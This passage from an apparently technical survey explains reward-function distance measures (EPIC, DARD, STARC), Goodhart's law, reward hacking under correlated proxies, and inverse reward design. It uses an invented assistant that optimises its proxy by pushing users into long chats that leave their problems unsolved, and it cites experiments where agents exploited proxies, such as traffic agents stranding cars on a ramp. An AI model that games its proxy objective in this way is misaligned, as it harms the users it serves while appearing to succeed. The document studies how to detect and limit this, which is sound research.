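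The ambiguity also becomes dangerous when the environment changes. Suppose the assistant can either give advice or have a pleasant chat, which has a guaranteed reward of 4. When the advice works half the time, its expected reward is 5 under both the function that rewards success and the one that rewards failure, so a system with either function would give advice. If the advice improves and works 90% of the time, its expected reward is 9 under the first function but only 1 under the second. A system with the second function would therefore switch to chatting once its advice became reliable.

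Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data cannot reveal redistribution, then wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes differ between training and deployment, the learned function could give that action any expected reward. Records of users' actions have this weakness. Comparisons of complete runs are safer, at least for results that were possible in training, because raters can respond to the result that occurred. Developers can reduce the ambiguity by combining data sources that have different ambiguities, but most sources have similar ones within a single environment. Collecting data in several environments is more promising.

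### EPIC

A common way to test a learned reward function is to train a policy on it and score the policy with the true reward function. This takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may only mean that training failed. The policy can also score well when the learned function is wrong. If the learned function ranks the best of three destinations correctly but swaps the other two, the agent will go to the best one until it becomes unreachable, and then to the worst.

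Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed comparing the functions directly. Their measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and has two steps:

1. Standardise each reward function to remove shaping:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over these draws.

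2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the standardised functions over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and convert it to the Pearson distance:

   D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The shaping cancels because the averages in the first step contain the same potentials as the reward, with opposite signs. In the two-state example, with both states equally likely, the average shaped reward is 6 for a move from "home", −4 for a move from "app", and 1 overall. The standardised reward for moving from home to the app is therefore 10 + 0.9 × (−4) − 6 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5. The same calculation gives −0.5 for staying in the app and 0.5 for both moves to "home". The original rewards standardise to the same numbers, so the EPIC distance is 0. Without standardising, the Pearson distance would be 0.90.

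Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret. If a system follows the best policy for R_B instead of the best policy for R_A, its loss as measured by R_A is at most

16K × ‖R_A‖ × D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ is the overall size of the rewards, and K is large if the coverage distribution gives little weight to moves that the best policies make often. The limit can be very loose. If all four moves in the two-state example have equal weight, K is 4 and 16K/(1 − γ) is 640. Returns there only range from 0 to 10, so the limit tells us nothing unless the distance is below about 0.02.

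In practice, the distance was more informative than the limit suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They compared several reward functions with the true one, trained policies on them, and scored those policies with the true reward function. A policy trained on the true reward function scored −5.2.

| Reward function | EPIC distance (random moves) | EPIC distance (random and expert moves) | True return after training |
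|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| IRL, rewards depend on states | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| IRL, rewards depend on states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, small distances went with good returns, and the pattern also held in a second maze with the wall in a different place. The researchers designed the fifth function, Mirage, to defeat the measure. It matches the true rewards everywhere except near one remote spot, where its reward is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reached that spot, so Mirage had the smallest measured distance of the five. A comparison with welfare has the same weakness. If an assistant's objective conflicts with its users' welfare only in situations that test conversations rarely reach, the measured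 distance will be small.

### DARD

EPIC's averages include moves that cannot happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has no training data for such moves, so its values there may be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the random states from a model of what can follow each action. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

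C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ is a possible next state after s, and S″ is one after s′. The Pearson distance follows, as in EPIC.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" compares two measures of the distance between reward functions, EPIC and DARD, in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One learned function led to policies as good as those trained on the true rewards, but its EPIC distance from the true rewards was 0.69, while its DARD distance was 0.03. With a simulated robot arm, EPIC put a function that led to poor policies slightly closer to the true rewards than one that led to good policies, while DARD ranked them correctly. DARD works badly when all the moves available from a state have nearly the same reward, because small errors in the learned function then dominate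 the comparison.

### STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of measures that also remove redistribution. The name stands for Standardised Reward Comparison. One version works as follows:

1. Standardise. Pick any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under R. Then calculate

   c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

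   where S′ is drawn from the actual results of taking action a in state s. Averaging over these results removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping.

2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size ‖c(R)‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, to remove scaling. Call the result s(R). If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it unchanged.

3. Measure. Take half the L2 distance:

   d(R₁, R₂) = ½‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

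In the two-state example, a policy that picks the next state at random has V = 5 in both states under the original rewards. Under the shaped rewards, V is 15 at home and 5 in the app. The standardised reward for staying at home is therefore 1 − 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 under the original rewards and 2 − 15 + 0.9 × 15 = 0.5 under the shaped rewards. The standardised rewards for the other moves also match, so the distance is 0.

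A hypothetical example shows how far EPIC and STARC distances can differ. Each day is good or bad for a user with equal probability, whatever the assistant does. The user's welfare is 10 on a good day and −10 on a bad one, plus 1 if the assistant helps and minus 1 if it stalls. The assistant's objective is the same except that it loses 1 for helping and gains 1 for stalling. The correlation between the two functions is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, and with no shaping to remove, the EPIC distance is only 0.10. But the assistant controls only whether it helps, and on that the two functions are exact opposites. STARC averages out the difference between good and bad days and gives a distance of 1.

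### Limits on regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC measure limits regret from both sides. Suppose that R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then the loss from moving to π₂, as measured by R₁, satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where max J₁ and min J₁ are the highest and lowest expected returns that any policy can achieve under R₁. The constant U depends on the environment and the version of STARC, but not on the reward functions. There is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies of this kind, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). A small distance therefore rules out a large relative loss, and a large distance means that a substantial loss is possible. Any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues do not expect anyone to improve on STARC substantially.

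They argue that EPIC has neither property. Its upper limit on regret is proportional to the size of the rewards, rather than to how much of the return a policy can affect. In the example with good and bad days, the rewards are around 10 in size, mostly because of luck, and the assistant can change them by only 2 a day. EPIC also lacks the lower limit, since two functions can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies alike in every environment. They also criticise DARD because standardising a function with it may change how the function ranks policies, and because nobody has proved a limit on regret for it.

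The dispute is partly about what the measures are for. Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on one environment. They point out that no such measure can give a lower limit on regret in every environment, because where actions make no difference, every policy has the same return and therefore zero regret. If the assistant in the example later gained control over whether days were good or bad, its objective and the user's welfare would mostly agree, as the EPIC distance of 0.10 suggests. STARC is the better choice when developers know the environment the system will operate in.

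Skalse and colleagues also tested how well each measure correlated with the regret from optimising the wrong reward function, using 49,152 pairs of functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the version of STARC described above. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. EPIC was more sensitive to such details. Its correlation fell to 0.052 when they kept its standardising step but measured size and distance by the largest entries.

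### What the distance means

The STARC distance is 0 when two objectives rank policies identically and 1 when their rankings are reversed. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the standardised functions, while unrelated functions, with a correlation of 0, are 0.71 apart. In inverse reinforcement learning, a slightly wrong discount factor can cause a distance of about 0.5, which therefore indicates partial agreement but still allows serious losses.

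The invented month with the assistant involves a single choice among outcomes, with no shaping or redistribution, so standardising only requires subtracting each column's mean. The correlation of 0.50 between the system's utilities and the user's life satisfaction gives a distance of 0.50. Relabelling the answers 3, 6 and 7 as 3, 4 and 10 raises the distance to 0.72.

| | Original answers | Relabelled answers |
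|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Loss if the system gets its favourite outcome, C | 25% | 86% |
| Largest loss from any choice the system accepts | 85% | 97% |

The losses are shares of the gap between the user's best and worst outcomes. The largest loss comes from a strange choice between A (problem solved, user leaves) and a gamble with an 80% chance of D (problem unsolved, user leaves) and a 20% chance of C (problem unsolved, long chats). The system is indifferent between the two because both have an expected utility of 2. On the original answers, the gamble lowers the user's expected satisfaction from 7 to 3.6. A worst-case limit has to allow for this gamble even if the assistant never faces it. If the assistant can always bring about C, the relevant loss is 25%, and the limit greatly overstates the danger.

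In large environments, researchers have to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues tested a version of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2 on a simulated robot arm. They estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, though the true distance was 0. The estimates for the other functions were still in the expected order, with a similar function at 1.26, a random one at 1.38 and the exact opposite at 1.71. Such estimates can therefore help researchers rank candidates, but they can't certify that any one candidate is safe.

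*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) describes a related problem, which is that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when many conceivable moves are missing from the sample. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Calculating STARC's value function V can also take about as much work as finding a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid. The paper's alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the standardising step. In the paper's experiments, it was better than the earlier measures at recognising when two inferred reward functions came from the same agent.

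### Comparing language models' rewards

Two surveys, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), list EPIC, DARD and STARC among the ways to evaluate reward models. Several recent studies of language models' rewards have used simpler comparisons.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the objective behind RLHF. They collect answers to the same prompts from a model before and after RLHF, then train a separate network to score the later model's answers higher. The reconstructed scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the known rewards, though a correlation of 0.89 is still a Pearson distance of 0.23. New policies trained on the reconstructed rewards won between 48% and 52% of head-to-head comparisons with the original RLHF models. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that many reward functions fit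 the same policy, and aim only for one that explains how RLHF changed the model.

A correlation between scores for whole answers can be misleading in much the same way as in the two-state example. The prompt is the starting state, so adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt does not change which answers are best. Suppose one question is about debt and another is about sleep, and each has a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0. A reward model scores the good and bad debt answers 11 and 10, and the good and bad sleep answers 1 and 0. The correlation between its scores and the true values is 1 within each question but only 0.10 across all four answers. The correlation can also be too high, when both functions give high scores to answers to easy questions but disagree about which answers to each question are better. Researchers can avoid both errors by comparing answers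 to the same prompt.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data. Their scores for the same answer varied substantially, with an average variance above 4. Some of this variance could arise because some models score every answer higher by a constant amount, so the researchers also examined the gap between each model's scores for an accepted and a rejected answer, which a constant shift does not affect.

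Rank agreement avoids problems of scale and zero point but ignores how large the differences are. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) uses reward models' scores to rank possible answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever, and compares the results with rankings by human voters. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.29 between models and people and 0.55 between models. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.29 means that two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs. The voters also saw images and could apply their own standards, so not all of the disagreement is due to the reward models.

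### Applying the measures to welfare

In most of these experiments, researchers could compare against a known reward function or a set of human rankings. No welfare function is known for an assistant's users, so developers would have to build one from the indicators and choices available to them, and define it on the same states as the system's objective. The measures don't help with either task, and they treat any mistakes in the result as part of the users' welfare.

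Developers could allow for the error in an estimated welfare function if they knew how far it was from the true one. EPIC and STARC distances obey the triangle inequality, so if the estimate is at most 0.1 from the true welfare function, a system whose utility function is 0.2 from the estimate is at most 0.3 from the true function. Gleave and colleagues suggest this approach for benchmarks whose true rewards take a lot of resources to evaluate, but for welfare, the bound of 0.1 would itself be a guess.

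STARC also requires information about the effects of each action. Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation, because samples from the environment are enough and reinforcement learning already depends on them. This argument is convincing for a robot arm in a simulator. For an assistant, the samples would have to include how people's debts, sleep and friendships change after different kinds of advice. Collecting them would take months and might require experiments on users. Simulating users would be faster, but we would then be measuring the distance in the simulation rather than among real users.

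Developers can calculate the distance from a system's utility function to several plausible welfare functions, which might differ in how they weight happiness and financial security or how they space survey answers. If the system's function is far from all of them, its objective probably conflicts with users' welfare. If it is close to some and far from others, the conclusion depends on assumptions about welfare that the developers have not yet justified.

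## Testing whether the match survives optimisation

An indicator can track welfare well until somebody tries to raise the indicator itself. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The invented assistant shows how this can happen. Suppose that 40% of its users ordinarily end the month in A (problem solved, user stops), 40% in B (problem solved, user stays), 10% in C (problem unsolved, long chats) and 10% in D (problem unsolved, user leaves). Average life satisfaction is then 6.5, and the average AI utility is 4.2. If we weight each outcome by its share of users, the covariance between the two is 1.1 and their standard deviations are 2.89 and 1.20, so the correlation is

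1.1 / (2.89 × 1.20) = 0.32

Moving every user to C maximises the assistant's utility, raising it from 4.2 to 10, but lowers average satisfaction from 6.5 to 6.0. A developer who looked only at the correlation above might miss this and conclude that the utility function was a passable guide to satisfaction.

The positive correlation comes entirely from the users in D, who do badly on both measures. Among the other 90%, the correlation is −0.71. An assistant that optimises hard soon has no users left to move out of D. Moving users from A to B then raises its utility without changing their satisfaction, but moving them to C raises it further and makes them less satisfied.

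Milder optimisation would have helped. Suppose the assistant can preview n possible months for each user, drawn at random from the ordinary mix, and bring about the one with the highest AI utility:

| Months previewed (n) | Average AI utility | Average life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 4.2 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 6.77 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.59 |
| 7 | 8.1 | 6.48 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 6.35 |
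| 100 | 10.0 | 6.00 |

With two previews, the share of users in D falls from 10% to 1%, and satisfaction rises. With seven, more than half of users are in C and satisfaction is below its starting point. A developer who tested only two previews would see both numbers improve and might optimise harder.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), who distinguish four versions of Goodhart's law:

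- Regressional: the proxy equals the thing we want plus noise, so choosing a high proxy score partly means choosing lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimisation leads to unusual situations in which the proxy no longer tracks what we want.
- Causal: the proxy and the thing we want go together without the first causing the second, so raising the proxy directly achieves nothing.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims manipulates the proxy.

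The regressional version is the mildest. If the noise is independent and both it and the true value follow bell curves, a proxy score x above average predicts a true value that is above average by

x × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, a score 2 points above average predicts a true value only 1 point above average, but a higher proxy score still always predicts a higher true value. When Gao and colleagues saw true values fall as proxy scores rose, they concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or another version of the law applied.

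### A definition of reward hacking

Researchers call the exploitation of a flawed proxy reward hacking, but it is hard to say exactly what counts. If a developer rewarded a system for the opposite of what they wanted, the result would be terrible, but the reward was never a reasonable proxy. And a system that does only moderately well has not necessarily exploited anything. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, deal with both difficulties by referring to a base policy, the ordinary behaviour under which the proxy looked reasonable. The 2025 version of their definition has two parts:

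- A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The assistant's utility function meets the first condition, with r = 0.32. Moving everyone to C meets the second, because 6.0 is less than 6.5.

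The verdict depends on the base policy. If a quarter of users had started in each outcome, average satisfaction would have been 5.75, and moving everyone to C would have counted as an improvement. Developers who compare their system with a bad starting point can therefore avoid the label even when users could easily have been better off. In the example, putting everyone in A or B would have given a satisfaction of 7.

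A positive correlation is also a much weaker guarantee than a small STARC distance, which limits the loss over all policies. The correlation is measured only under the base policy, so the proxy and the true reward can differ by any amount in states that policy never visits.

### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies fail because they omit something people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that under certain assumptions this eventually makes people worse off, however good the proxy seems at first. They assume that:

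- People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility U increases with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.
- The system has a fixed proxy that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The system eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

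They also need a condition on trade-offs. For every level of utility u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, if we push any attribute far enough in either direction, the resulting state is impossible or has utility below u. This holds, for example, if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of a further unit never becomes negligible, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

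The theorem is that optimisation then drives utility down to u or below, for any u we choose, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. Compactness guarantees that, among the states with utility of at least u, there is one with the highest proxy score. Lowering the ignored attribute a little from that state frees resources for an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy score. The maximum proxy score must therefore lie among the states with utility below u. Without compactness, the result fails for some incomplete proxy.

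Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two. As the system shifts resources towards them, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy is only 10 there and can still rise. If no attribute can go below 0, the proxy is highest at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, lower than at the start.

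Some real systems will not meet the assumptions. For example, an assistant that can take away at most an hour of a user's sleep cannot do unlimited harm by ignoring sleep. The theorem also doesn't show how soon the losses begin, so a system that stops optimising early may do only good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. The first is to have the system leave the attributes the proxy ignores exactly as they are. If the proxy values the other attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But it is hard to make a system avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works if the system wastes nothing and does not change the world too much between updates. This remedy also requires that the system not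 interfere with the updates.

Including every attribute people care about is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all of these attributes, and finds conditions under which catastrophic proxies still exist. For example, an assistant could value both sleep and conversation but trade them off in a way its users would hate.

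Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, approach the problem by asking how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. They consider a very capable system that pursues a fixed objective defined on outcomes. In their simplest model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only some outcomes are attainable. Nobody knows in advance which ones those will be, so the objective has to rank a safe outcome first whichever they are. If p is the chance that a given outcome is attainable, q is the share of outcomes that are safe, and the system should end in a safe outcome with a probability of at least v, the objective must contain at least

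(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what people want. With p at one in a million, q = 0.01 and v = 0.5, this comes to about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because they think that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes and that an objective would have to cover millions or billions of them.

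The calculation also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. People's values don't fit this assumption, since someone who dislikes losing sleep over one chat will probably dislike losing it over another. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the number of groups would still be huge. That last claim seems less certain than the theorem.

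They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even a proxy with very little information about people's preferences can improve on the starting point, if the proxy is suitable and the system optimises it only a little. The version of the assistant with two previews is an example.

### What happened when researchers optimised proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran one of the first systematic experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, managing a diabetic patient's blood glucose, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, varying the size of the agents' networks and, in some tasks, the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations.

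Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward. In four of those cases, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour once the network was large enough. In one traffic task, the true goal included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down, while the people on the ramp waited indefinitely.

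Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies had been bad from the start. They measured the correlation between proxy and true reward early in training and again for the agent with the highest proxy reward. True reward often fell even though the correlation was clearly positive at both points. Correlation is still worth measuring, because very high correlations went with good results and the most harmful proxies had negative correlations.

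The correlation can depend heavily on whose behaviour we measure. For the traffic proxy, it was negative for the agents that Pan and colleagues trained, but positive when Laidlaw and colleagues later measured it under a policy that imitates human drivers. The two groups also disagreed about which glucose objective was the true one. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might choose the cheapest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. Optimising either objective gave poor results on the other, and we can't determine by experiment which of them is the patient's welfare.

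Gao and colleagues studied reward models for language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, much like the assistant choosing between previews.

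In both cases, the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline smaller. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance.

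*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far developers can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They model training as a choice among answers whose true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the data contain M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, and the KL divergence from the original policy is at most K, the average gain in true value is at most

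σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy cannot raise this limit and may only exploit errors in the proxy. With p = 0.01, 600 comparisons support a K of about 2.6, and 300,000 support about 8.7. Collecting 500 times as much data less than doubles this limit.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score did grow very slowly with the amount of data. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation and ln M for 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences.

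Developers can use this design to test an assistant. They would keep one welfare indicator, such as follow-up interviews a month later, out of training and record it alongside the proxy as optimisation increases. If the proxy keeps rising while the other indicator levels off, they should stop optimising. They should also look separately at the cases with the highest proxy scores, because optimisation makes those cases common. In the example, comparing C with A and B would have revealed the problem before any training.

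This test has two weaknesses. Sudden changes like those in the traffic task give little warning, so a good trend in small models may not continue in larger ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. The held-back indicator is also only a proxy. When Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward for a language model, they found that enough optimisation could exploit that reward model too.

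### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A proxy is most reliable under the base policy, so one response is to penalise a system for moving away from that policy. RLHF already does this with a penalty on KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It could prevent the gold score from declining, but it didn't improve the score at any given distance from the base policy.

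Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, and apply it to how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. When each user has only one outcome, as in the example, it is

χ² = Σ (new share)² / (old share) − 1

Let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

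true gain / σ ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved. The guarantee requires that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did.

Moving everyone to C gives χ² = 1/0.1 − 1 = 9 and g = 5.8/2.89 = 2.0. The right-hand side is −2.7, so the theorem guarantees only that satisfaction falls by no more than 3.2 points. If the assistant makes a smaller change, shifting the shares of A, B, C and D from 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% to 31.2%, 47.2%, 15.8% and 5.8%, its average utility rises to 5.0 and χ² is 0.084. The theorem then guarantees that satisfaction rises by at least 0.06 points, and the actual gain is 0.11.

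Chi-squared divergence penalises a policy more heavily than KL divergence does for making rare outcomes common. Moving everyone to C gives a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3. If only 1% of users had started in C, the divergences would be 99 and 4.6.

The usual penalty compares only the actions a policy takes in each situation, so it can stay small even when small changes in action add up to a large change in outcome. In the glucose task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy by this measure, but it left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in how often the patient reached each glucose level prevented this. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

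Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four realistic settings. The scores below are medians over five training runs, and higher is better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
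| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every proxy led to reward hacking. The chi-squared penalty beat the usual penalty in all four settings, although a KL penalty on the situations reached did even better in the pandemic task (−10.24). Training on the true reward gave a far better result in that task than any of the penalties, which shows how much caution can limit performance.

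These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which developers would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point this out and propose a method that does not need it. They consider every reward function with a correlation of r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a stronger guarantee:

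true gain / σ ≥ rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the small shift in the example, χ² equals g², so the last term is zero and the guaranteed gain equals the actual gain of 0.11 points. For moving everyone to C, the guarantee limits the loss to 1.8 points instead of 3.2.

In experiments on the same kinds of task, the new method had better worst-case results than the earlier one and remained competitive on the true reward. The earlier method undertrained the network that estimates the divergence, so its policies still reached some situations that the base policy never did. Training that network more thoroughly accounted for part of the improvement. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did well when those features were the right ones, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on other features.

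Both methods need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. Choosing r is harder for welfare, because developers can measure only the correlation between the assistant's utility and an indicator. Suppose life satisfaction has a correlation of 0.8 with welfare, and the assistant's utility has a correlation of 0.32 with life satisfaction. The utility's correlation with welfare could then be anywhere from −0.32 to 0.82. If it is negative, neither guarantee applies.

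### Treating the stated objective as evidence

A penalty for leaving the base policy doesn't help a system decide what to do in a situation the base policy never reached. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that the system should treat the reward function its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, not as the definition of it. This resembles inverse reinforcement learning, except that the evidence is the designers' reward function instead of a person's behaviour.

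The key assumption is that designers tend to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Let V(w, w̃) be the value, by the standard of a possible true reward function w, of the behaviour that the stated reward function w̃ produces in those situations. Then

P(w given w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(βV(w, w̃)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before the system sees the stated reward, and β measures how well designers choose. Z(w) is the sum of exp(βV(w, v)) over every reward function v the designers could have stated.

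Suppose the developer of the assistant could have stated either "reward long chats" or "reward short chats". In tests, rewarding long chats led to B, because users stayed while the assistant solved their problems, and rewarding short chats led to D. The developer might really want long chats, solved problems or short visits. If the outcome of a test is worth 1 when it provides what the developer wants and 0 otherwise, and β = 2, a developer who wants solved problems will state "reward long chats" with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 88%. The developer does state it, and the assistant updates its beliefs:

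| What the developer wants | Probability before | Chance of stating "reward long chats" | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chats | 25% | 88% | 32% |
| Solved problems | 50% | 88% | 64% |
| Short visits | 25% | 12% | 4% |

The statement makes short visits unlikely, but it doesn't help the assistant choose between long chats and solved problems, because the two went together in the tests. If the assistant later chooses between A and C, it gives A an expected value of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and C 0.32, so it chooses A, whereas an assistant that took the stated reward literally would choose C.

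Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated world where a robot's designer had planned for grass and dirt but not for lava. A robot that took its reward function literally often drove into the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design inferred that the designer's choice of reward function gave no information about lava. It planned for the worst of the plausible reward functions, and so usually avoided the lava. The same caution would also keep it away from unexpected things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for something else.

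Inverse reward design is closely related to assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell and three of the same colleagues had formalised in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a person and an AI system both try to maximise the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The system learns about it from the person's actions, which can include writing down a reward function. The system also has a reason to ask. In the example, choosing A immediately has an expected value of 0.68, while a truthful answer about what the developer wants would let the assistant get 1 in every case, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.32.

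The main objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept, is that the method cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward function or a reasonable approximation of it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on their method, likewise starts from a prior over possible true rewards. The formula also assumes that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern, whereas a real designer may overlook the same thing every time.

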